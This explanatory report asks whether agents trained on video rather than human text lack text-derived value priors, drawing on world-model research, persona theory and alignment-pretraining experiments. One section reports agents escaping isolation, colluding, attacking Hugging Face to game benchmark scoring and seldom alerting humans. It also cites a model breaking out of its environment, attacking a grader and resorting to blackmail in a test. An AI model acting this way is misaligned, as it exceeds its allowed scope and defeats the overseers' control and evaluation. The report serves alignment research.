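# Loss of human-text value priors in agents trained mainly on video and sensory data

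## What text-trained and video-trained systems learn from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, which is full of judgments about what is good, rude, fair or forbidden. Some researchers think a model absorbs enough of these judgments to give its developers a head start on alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable norms. Here, "text value prior" means the concepts, norms and behavioral tendencies that a model picks up from human writing before anyone trains it to behave well. Some laboratories now want to build agents from video, robot sensors and interaction instead. It is unclear whether such "text-light" agents, trained on little or no human writing, would lack the head start, and what could replace it. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose agent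 of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from components of such agents and from smaller, related systems.

### Learning from text

A language model starts out as a neural network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are set at random. Its developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This is called next-token prediction. It is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from hidden or future parts of the data, so nobody has to label anything. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports that two openly available models, Qwen2.5-72B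 and Llama-3-70B, were trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens.

This first stage, pretraining, yields a base model, which continues any text it receives in a plausible way. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, describes the main methods in a published conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). In one method, experts write good answers and the model trains on them. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's own answers and training shifts the model toward the ones they preferred. For programs and mathematical proofs, a computer can check the answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining.

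LeCun argues that post-training never covers enough cases. Experts can prepare a model for common questions, but the rare ones are endless, and the model may suddenly produce nonsense when it meets one. He was talking about knowledge, but if conduct works the same way, a model in a situation that no rater anticipated relies on what it learned in pretraining. It then matters a good deal whether it learned from human writing or from video, such as traffic footage.

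### Learning from video

Predicting the next moment of a video turned out to be much harder than predicting the next word, though the tasks look similar. LeCun had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before text prediction took off. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames, and the earlier frames do not contain enough information to predict most of the detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

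Some video-trained systems generate frames. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes generators that take a text prompt, such as a request for a video of a person walking, from generators that take an action. An action-driven generator computes how a scene looks after, for example, the player turns left, then uses that output as the starting point for the next step. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 works this way. Its training video has no action labels, and the model infers the type of action from the change between frames. Nvidia's Cosmos is also a generator, and a post-trained version of it outputs motor commands for robots instead of pictures.

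The alternative is to give up on pixels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts abstract features of the missing or future video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained Meta's video model of that name by minimizing

$$\big\|\,P_\phi(\Delta_y,\,E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\,\big\|_1$$

Here *y* is a video clip and *x* is the same clip with patches cut out. The encoder *E* turns *x* into lists of numbers, called features. The predictor *P* uses these features, along with learned markers Δ that indicate where the missing patches were, to predict the features of the missing parts. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the sum of the absolute differences between these predictions and the features that the encoder computes from the full clip.

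An encoder that gave the same output for every video would make the prediction trivial and reduce the error to zero, a failure researchers call collapse. Two details of the formula guard against this. The target features come from a slow-moving average of the encoder's parameters (θ with a bar), and the stop-gradient operation, sg, keeps training from adjusting the target to match the prediction. More recent methods drop both devices and add a penalty that keeps the features spread out like a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) trained video encoders with such a penalty in *LeVJEPA* and matched or beat V-JEPA 2 on identical data with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. The computation needed to pretrain on unlabeled video is therefore falling quickly.

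Training favors features that help predict the missing part of the clip, and the encoder can drop the rest. Nothing in the formula refers to good or bad outcomes, so the encoder reliably keeps a fact about people, such as that they wait in line or that one of them is angry, only if it helps predict the video.

Assran and colleagues pretrained V-JEPA 2 on 22 million items from four public video collections and a set of photographs, including more than 1 million hours of video. General YouTube footage makes up most of the hours but only about 19% of the samples drawn during training. YouTube tutorials make up 32%, photographs (treated as motionless videos) 25%, and short clips of human actions the remainder. The team also enlarged the encoder from 300 million to about 1 billion parameters, trained it for longer, and increased the resolution and clip length. Together these changes raised average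 accuracy on six image and video classification tests by 4 points, to 88.2%.

This stage used no captions or other language supervision, but human choices still shaped the data. The team filtered the general YouTube footage by keeping scenes that resembled four existing video collections of people doing things, including one filmed in kitchens. Some writing presumably also appeared in the footage, on signs and in on-screen titles. Even so, the encoder has processed a huge amount of human activity with almost no human commentary on it.

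An encoder does not act, so developers add a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun used the term in this sense in an April 2026 lecture. A planner can then try out actions inside the model and pick the ones with the best predicted result. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes separating learning how the world works from deciding what to do as an advantage, because the same model can then serve many goals. This separation is a problem for values, because a world model may predict quite accurately that a glass will break or a bystander will fall, but another component still has to score those outcomes as bad.

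### How much text current systems contain

LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a clear, small-scale example of a system trained without text. It is a world model with 15 million parameters, trained on raw pixels and the accompanying actions, with no reward signal. The data came from simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position or moving between two rooms, and training takes a few hours on one graphics processor. To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome has features close to those of the picture. The model captures some physics, since its prediction error rose sharply when objects teleported and much less when they changed color.

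Most systems that people call video AI or world models also learn from a good deal of text. A video generator that follows text prompts needs training videos paired with descriptions. In September 2026, the San Francisco company World Labs presented Atlas as a world model for "spatial intelligence". Atlas handles text natively alongside images, video and 3D scenes, and the company pretrained it on all four from the start (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026). Vision-language-action models, which now control many experimental robots, begin as vision-language models, which are trained on images or video together with text, and then learn to output movements.

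| System | What it learns from | Where human text enters |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-only world models (LeWorldModel) | Pixels and actions from small simulated tasks | Nowhere |
| V-JEPA 2 before anyone attaches a language model | Over 1 million hours of internet video, plus photographs | Only as writing visible in the picture |
| Caption-conditioned video generators | Video paired with descriptions | Captions in training, prompts in use |
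| Vision-language-action robots | Robot data, on top of a model trained on images and text | The underlying vision-language model, plus written instructions |
| Language models | Trillions of tokens of text, often with images added | Almost everywhere |

The ordering is qualitative, since nobody has measured these systems on a common scale. Still, the gap between the second and third rows is large. One of the first two entries is a toy-sized model, and the other is an encoder that cannot act without an added planner. Assran and colleagues added a planner that moves a robot arm toward a goal picture, and the result is probably the closest thing to a text-free agent working in the real world. They also attached a language model to the encoder so that it could answer questions about videos. From the third row down, the systems train on text from early on, so findings about their values are weak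 evidence of what video alone would have produced.

We also can't infer a system's training data from its architecture. Balestriero and LeCun trained JEPAs purely on text, the largest on 116 billion tokens, and they argue that next-token prediction is itself a kind of JEPA in which the beginning of a document is used to predict its continuation. If they are right, a text-light agent is distinguished by its data, and a company that commits to JEPAs can still train them on text.

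### AMI Labs and the case for sensor data

The most prominent effort in this direction is LeCun's own. In November 2025, after 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the company he was leaving. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that within weeks LeCun was in fundraising talks for a startup called Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, that would build systems able to understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), dated March 10, reports a $1.03 billion funding round. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office led the round, and other backers include Nvidia and Toyota's venture fund. The company works from Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. According to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the round valued AMI, then less than three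 months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money.

Following directly from the JEPA work, AMI Labs aims to build world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data, ignore the unpredictable details and let an agent plan its actions, "subject to safety guardrails". Its founders believe that "real intelligence does not start in language". LeCun often uses children to make this argument. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than any chatbot can by reading the whole internet. There is also a commercial argument, since a jet engine or a steel mill produces readings from thousands of sensors and very little prose. Tran lists manufacturers, car makers and aerospace firms among AMI's intended customers.

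Others share the diagnosis. The Associated Press report *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Overworld, whose founder left a doctorate on language models because he thought the fundamental research was over. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that these companies, including AMI, had still not said what their products would be, and that some partners and suppliers did not know exactly what the companies were working on. So outsiders cannot yet check how much text an AMI agent would contain, though the text-only JEPAs that LeCun and Balestriero published under the company's name in October suggest it may contain some.

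As of December 2026, text-trained systems are far more capable than video-trained ones. LeCun said at Brown in April that the industry's hope of reaching human-level intelligence with language models was "complete BS", and that hardly any of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. Results since then count against the broad version of that claim, because language models achieved them despite whatever foresight they lack. OpenAI (2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days.

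LeCun's narrower claim, that language models are helpless in the physical world, is harder to judge from these results because neither involved touching anything. Video-trained systems are getting better at handling objects. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate of real robot grasping by 20 points over the earlier V-JEPA 2 planner. But picking up objects is still far from running a factory, and Maes and colleagues name short planning horizons as a limitation of LeWorldModel. LeCun said at Brown that within five years, people might at the very best be convinced that they are on a good path toward human-level intelligence.

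## How training on human text gives a model values

If an agent trained mainly on video becomes capable, it matters what it missed by not reading. Human writing can supply three things that people often lump together as values. It supplies concepts, so that a model can tell a cruel act from a clumsy one. It supplies norms, so that the model knows people condemn cruelty and forgive clumsiness. And it may supply dispositions, so that the model tends not to act cruelly. An agent can have the concepts and know the norms without having the dispositions. A good con artist, for example, understands honesty and knows that everyone expects it, but deceives people anyway. Few people doubt that large language models have the concepts and know the norms, so the debate is mostly about dispositions.

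### The case for alignment by default

A detailed version of the optimistic argument comes from Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default*, an undated essay that discusses events from April 2026. It begins with the kind of AI that people worried about in the 2010s, a system that would use a learned world model to pursue an objective its designers had specified, or would learn by trial and error from occasional rewards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example was a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Such a machine might understand human values, but nothing would make it act on them. Developers instead built systems that imitate huge quantities of human output.

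According to the essay, predicting human text requires a model to track how people judge things. A Reddit post saying that taxes are dumb contains no moral philosophy, but a model trained on millions of such posts learns what people complain about and how others respond. To predict what follows an excuse, the model has to detect that the speaker accepts a standard and is claiming an exception to it.

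The next step is more contentious. The meaning of words depends on how people use them, so a model may be unable to learn meanings without also learning the norms of use. The essay suggests that a system whose skill consists in applying those norms may not be able to stay indifferent to them. If so, human norms already shape the model's most probable outputs, and post-training only has to select among existing behaviors. The essay concludes that we should expect language models to be partly aligned by default, and some of that alignment to deepen as models grow.

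As evidence, the essay cites a March 2026 study of how well models predict people's decisions in strategic games. Base models beat their post-trained versions by nearly 10 to 1 when a game had several rounds, which gave players a chance to reciprocate and retaliate. Post-trained models did better on one-round games. This supports the claim that pretraining teaches a model how people behave. But people in these games also take revenge, so a model can predict them well without being nice.

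The essay also cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuned models tended to revert toward their pretraining behavior once the post-training signal disappeared. This suggests that pretraining has a lasting effect on a model's behavior, and that the safe behavior added in post-training is the easiest part to lose.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made an earlier version of the argument in *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that most people turn out reasonably decent even though parents have only crude tools, such as role models, rewards and punishments, while AI developers control everything the system sees, can reset it to repeat an experiment, and can adjust its parameters directly. They also argued that human values are easy to learn, so a model would learn them before it became capable enough to be dangerous. *Quick takes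 on “AI is easy to control”* objected that this confuses knowing what humans want with caring about it.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) raised a different objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He found many of the optimistic claims plausible for systems trained like language models, where pretraining directly yields imitation of human text. But other people were building AI in quite different ways and taking Pope and Belrose's essay as reassurance. Byrnes asked the pair to disavow it for any future AI trained in a meaningfully different way.

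The Cosmos Institute argument has the same limit. Developers supposedly did not build AI by adding a specified objective to a learned world model, but LeWorldModel and the V-JEPA 2 robot planner work much like this.

The essay names two results that would prove it wrong. The first is that base models' tendency toward human behavior does not change with the prompt. The second bears directly on agents trained on little text. If developers trained an agent on no human-generated content, including language, demonstrations and human rewards, and post-training then aligned it as readily as it aligns a language model, that would mean human text contributes little to alignment.

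No one appears to have run this test, although some game-playing programs come close to the condition with no human content. The results might also be hard to interpret. An agent without language cannot follow written instructions, so post-training might be slow simply because developers have no good way to tell it what they want. A video-trained agent would fall somewhere in between, since its footage is full of people.

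### Characters in the training text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a possible way that judgments scattered across billions of documents could become a tendency to act in a particular way. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. In one example story, David gives Linda a lukewarm job reference because he wants the job himself. To continue the story, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. During pretraining, the model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to.

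On this view, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Bayes' rule expresses the strictest version of the idea. If *h* is a hypothesis about the character, *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response used in training, then

$$P(h \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

Training on *y* gives more weight to characters who would probably have said *y*. Each character's starting weight comes from pretraining, so training on *y* cannot increase the weight of a character the model never learned. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is somewhat overstated, but it makes the dependence on pretraining easy to see.

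The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express desires to harm people or take over the world. The code had nothing to do with world domination, but someone who quietly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. The effect extends beyond malice. A model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the 19th century.

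Inoculation prompting tests this explanation by changing the context. Researchers trained a model on the same code but rewrote the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

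Other researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than the others they examined. Misbehavior increased when they amplified the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is.

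Researchers trained a language model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though the training included no demonstrations of this. So developers can change how a language model behaves just by describing the behavior, while an agent trained on video would presumably have to see it demonstrated.

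The persona account doesn't easily explain some results. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in which a user flips a coin. Heads meant the user would ask a harmless probability question, and tails meant the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. The base model gave roughly even odds in experiments of this kind, so the preference came from post-training and had spread beyond the Assistant character.

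Marks and colleagues also expect the account to fit less well as training moves away from text. Networks that learn board games from scratch by reinforcement learning become goal-directed without any characters to draw on. They suggest something similar could happen if developers train AI in settings very unfamiliar to people, such as handling industrial sensor data or directly operating hundreds of factories. AMI Labs hopes to serve customers in similar settings.

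### Changing what a model reads about AI

If a model's dispositions come from characters in its training text, then changing the text should change how the model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models that differed only in their training text about AI. They measured the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws on when asked to act as a given persona, which they call the alignment prior. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material.

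The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. These documents made up about 1% of the total. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

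Each model then answered 4,174 questions in the role of an AI assistant, choosing between one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles. The other 1,503 questions were based on textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effects carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before any post-training.

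| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would have been misaligned 50% of the time, so the first model did only slightly better than chance on the article questions, even after training on hundreds of billions of tokens of human writing and the moral judgments in it. The filtered model is probably a better guide to what general human writing contributes, and it beat chance by 19 percentage points on one set of questions and 28 on the other. Training on examples of AI behaving well reduced misaligned answers much more, and the effect carried over fully to the textbook questions.

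Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The differences shrank but remained. When instructed by a system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on aligned examples. Adding the aligned examples only in the last 1% of base training also worked. Average scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points.

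After post-training, though, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But bad examples inserted later had a lasting effect, and the aligned examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

The models were small, and the multiple-choice test measured which answers they picked rather than how they would act over a long task. All four models' training text also contained ordinary moral language. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining text can shift the alignment prior substantially, but it does not show what the prior would be in a model trained without text.

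The filtering experiment also shows that losing text would have some benefit. Ordinary discussion of AI made the unfiltered model do worse than the filtered one, by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Marks and colleagues give an example of what models pick up from such material. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to describe that goal as making paperclips. Post-training is unlikely to have encouraged this, but making paperclips is a standard goal in stories about AI takeover.

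An agent trained on sensor data would never have encountered those stories. It also could not use the remedy of adding 1% of written examples, which cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Nobody has an equivalent for an agent that cannot read.

### Knowing a norm and following it

The Cosmos Institute essay raises an objection to its own argument. A base model will play a saint or a villain depending on the prompt, and an actor who can play both equally well is not a saint. The essay replies that a model trained on the full range of human moral life has learned the structure that makes post-training work.

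This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim. In the weaker version, text supplies the concepts, the norms and many possible dispositions, but post-training still has to pick the right ones. The coin-flip result fits this version, since the preference for the harmless task appeared only after post-training. The essay also acknowledges that a small amount of hostile fine-tuning can undo the choice. Text's contribution is still valuable, because developers do not have to build a decent character from nothing.

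Marks and colleagues describe a less obvious way for norms to fail. In their example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to make Alice lie, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives the user even though no character has broken the norm against lying.

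### What reinforcement learning may wear away

Later training can also change whatever disposition the model starts with. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. The grader checks the result, so training reinforces whatever behavior produced a pass, including any cheating that went undetected. This could weaken the text value prior by selecting a worse character, since the persona account predicts that rewarding a model for cheating makes it more like someone who cheats. With enough training, the model might also develop goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from any character, as the board-game networks did.

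There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on graded tasks. Marks and colleagues think much larger post-training could make assistants less like personas, but they had not noticed such a change during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They cite conflicting studies on how much a model learns after pretraining. In one, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities that the base models lacked. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that most of a language model's behavioral inclinations came from pretraining, but he described post-training as a fine-tuning step, and it is now much more than that.

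An incident in July 2026 showed how badly text-trained agents can behave even after all this training. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to break into software through a specified weakness. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they mainly hoped to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

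The agents had the relevant concepts and knew the norms. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical. One explained why it continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents tried to do so.

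A few agents held back. One recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But the second agent had itself found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read files from the company's servers.

The agents also strongly showed other human dispositions, including loyalty and a sense of obligation, but mostly toward each other. They shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, then appeared to go ahead because it had made a commitment and fairness required it.

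The Cosmos Institute essay came out before the attack, but it discusses similar cases. Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of a restricted environment and, in a separate test, tried to attack a model grading its work. The essay compares this to a desperate professional taking shortcuts, and says that models inherit "all of us", including our failings under pressure. It also cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which strengthening an internal representation of desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test. Anthropic traced such representations largely to pretraining. If this is right, clearer tasks, better review and better incentives should help, as they do with people.

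METR's agents fit that description well, since they had impossible assignments and their colleagues were all engaged in the same misconduct. But the description would fit almost any misconduct, because people have done almost everything. The essay also treated the lack of catastrophic failures in real deployments as evidence for its view. The July attack began in a test and was not a catastrophe, but it makes that record look less reassuring.

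Reinforcement learning is the main rival explanation. OpenAI describes the model most involved as highly persistent, a trait that training on task success would be expected to produce. METR could not determine whether this was the cause, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, some readers blamed the impossible tasks, which are well known to provoke cheating, and others questioned whether the investigation was independent, since OpenAI could redact its findings.

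Whichever explanation is right, knowing the norms did not stop most of these agents. It did lead to the veto, the one refusal, and written doubts that investigators could later read. An agent without a value prior from human text might have joined the attack just as readily, and it would probably have left no record of doubts.

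## Imitating people versus predicting them

Language models pick up human dispositions, good and bad, because of the way developers use their predictions. To get output from a base model, they draw a token from its predicted probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. If $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, the chance that the model outputs token *a* is

$$\pi(a \mid x_{<t}) = p_\theta(x_t = a \mid x_{<t})$$

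The left side is the model's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, and the right side is its prediction of what a human writer would put next. The two are equal, so a base model that predicts people well also acts like them.

A planning agent instead uses its predictions to compare actions, and takes the one with the lowest cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; C\big(f(s, a)\big)$$

Here *s* is the current situation, the world model *f* predicts what follows if the agent takes action *a*, and the cost *C* is a number that is lower for outcomes the designers prefer. People appear only as part of what *f* predicts, just as objects and weather do. Even if the agent predicts people's behavior perfectly, that behavior affects its choice of action only by changing the cost.

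### A robot arm that plans

The planner that Assran and colleagues added to V-JEPA 2 works this way. They froze the video encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on recordings from the public Droid collection of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. They used less than 62 hours of this footage, cut into four-second clips, and no information about what the operator was trying to do or whether it worked. The network learned to predict the features of the following frame from the current frame and the gripper's next movement. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

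As with LeWorldModel, the goal is a picture, and the planner looks for a series of movements that minimizes

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \big\|\,P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\,\big\|_1$$

*P* gives the predicted features after *T* movements, starting from the gripper's position $s_k$ and the features $z_k$ of the current camera image, and $z_g$ are the features of the goal picture. The planner draws random movements from a bell curve centered on not moving. It keeps those with the lowest cost, shifts and narrows the curve to fit them, and draws again. In one comparison it ran ten rounds of 800 samples, which took 16 seconds. The arm then makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts over.

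Assran and colleagues compared this planner with Octo, a robot policy that they fine-tuned to imitate the operators in the Droid recordings. They gave Octo a later frame of a recording as the goal and trained it to output the actions the operator had taken to get there. They then tested both systems in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo (imitates) | V-JEPA 2-AC (plans) |
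|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The samples are small and the systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that planning beats imitation in general. But it shows that developers can use the same recordings in two ways. When an operator fumbled a grasp, the recording gave Octo a movement to copy and V-JEPA 2-AC an example of what happens when a gripper closes in the wrong place.

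The operators still influenced the planner somewhat. The team limited each movement to about 13 centimeters because larger ones were unusual in the recordings. People also did part of the planning by supplying two intermediate pictures, as well as the final one, when the task was to pick up and place an object.

### Ahmed in the queue

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that when a language model outputs a particular step of a skillful plan, it is 99% because a human would output that step in similar circumstances. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and thinks nothing like it happens in brains. Someone who watches another person predicts sights and sounds, but acts by sending commands to their own muscles. People imitate each other only when they want to. You may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but you become less likely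 to if someone you despise does.

Byrnes supports the 99% figure with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the increase. Byrnes says the rule could stop holding if this kind of reinforcement learning grows enough, and developers have expanded it since.

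Byrnes expects future AI to work more like a brain, planning with a learned model of the world and favoring plans because of past rewards. Such an AI would see people the way an observer without social instincts sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer learns that Ahmed wants something, that queueing gets him an ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These are facts about what *is* the case, and they give the observer no reason to join the queue unless the observer already wants ice cream. Most people would feel some pull to do as others do, but Byrnes thinks that comes from an innate drive to fit in.

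Suppose a language model has trained on thousands of stories about people who want ice cream, and most of them join the back of the queue. Given the words "I wanted an ice cream, so I", the model will probably write that the speaker joined the queue. If its output controls a robot, the robot will usually queue, although nobody has given it a reason to. It will occasionally push in, because people in some of the stories do.

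Now suppose a planner has a world model trained on video of the same queue, and its goal is a picture of an ice cream in its gripper. The world model predicts that joining the back of the queue leads to the goal in ten minutes, and that stepping in front of Ahmed leads there in one minute but makes some people frown. If the planner looks two minutes ahead, only the second plan reaches the goal. The frowns matter only if they change the features of the final scene, and then they count the same way a change in the light would. A better world model might predict that the seller will refuse to serve anyone who pushes in, in which case the agent would queue, but only while the seller was watching.

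Byrnes accepts that a model that imitates people and acts kindly probably isn't secretly plotting something, because most people who act kindly aren't. He divides a language model's behavior into lasting kindness, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and incoherent or unpleasant behavior. Human writing contains far more of the first than the second. Human feedback removes most of the third but doesn't change the ratio of the first two, because raters can't tell them apart. Reinforcement learning on graded tasks probably increases the share of kindness that would turn into betrayal. An AI that never imitated human writing would have no lasting kindness to begin with, unless its designers wrote a reward function that produced it, which Byrnes considers an unsolved problem.

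The claim about indifference is better supported than the claim about betrayal. It follows directly from the formula that a planner ignores whatever its cost function leaves out. To scheme against people, an agent would also need a good model of them and the ability to make long plans. Byrnes is describing future systems that would have both, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC plans a few short arm movements at a time.

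One reader objected that people also absorb a lot by watching, without any reward. Infants learn that hidden objects still exist, apparently because everyone around them behaves as if they do, and children might absorb kindness the same way. Byrnes doubted the example, citing a study in which newly hatched chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if hidden objects still exist. He also argued that there is no culture where people are kind simply because it never occurred to them to be mean, so unlike the infants, they must be choosing, and what they choose depends on what they want.

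The reader mostly conceded but suggested that culture might shape people's drives early in life. That may be true of children, whose drives already respond to other people, but a planner with a fixed cost function has nothing comparable for culture to shape.

### Video generators as policies

Byrnes says there is no straightforward way for a person to translate what they observe into movements of their own. Robot engineers have built one. A video generator produces footage of a robot or person doing the task, and an inverse dynamics model infers which movements would turn each frame into the next. If *o* is what the camera has seen, *g* is the task, *o′* is the future video and *a* is the movements, then

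$$p(o', a \mid o, g) = p(o' \mid o, g)\;p(a \mid o, o')$$

The first factor on the right is the video generator and the second is the inverse dynamics model. Together they form a policy that needs no cost function. The robot does whatever the generator predicts will happen next.

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, tested this with UniPi, a system that received a picture of a simulated table and a written instruction, such as to put a red block to the right of a cyan one. On instructions it had not seen in training, UniPi completed 60.1% of simple placements, compared with 13.2% for the best of four methods that predicted movements directly. The 200,000 training videos showed a scripted program moving the blocks, so in this test UniPi imitated a program rather than a person.

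The inverse dynamics model does not need to contain any human habits. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) recommends one that can learn from limited data, ideally just recordings of the robot trying out its own movements. Any human influence would then come from the video generator.

Newer systems often combine the two parts in one network. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) took a generator trained on internet video and trained it further on about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot in homes, restaurants, shops and offices. The resulting model, DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters and predicts video and movements together. In unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects, it completed on average 62.2% of each task of a kind it had trained on, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten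 tasks missing from its training data, such as untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

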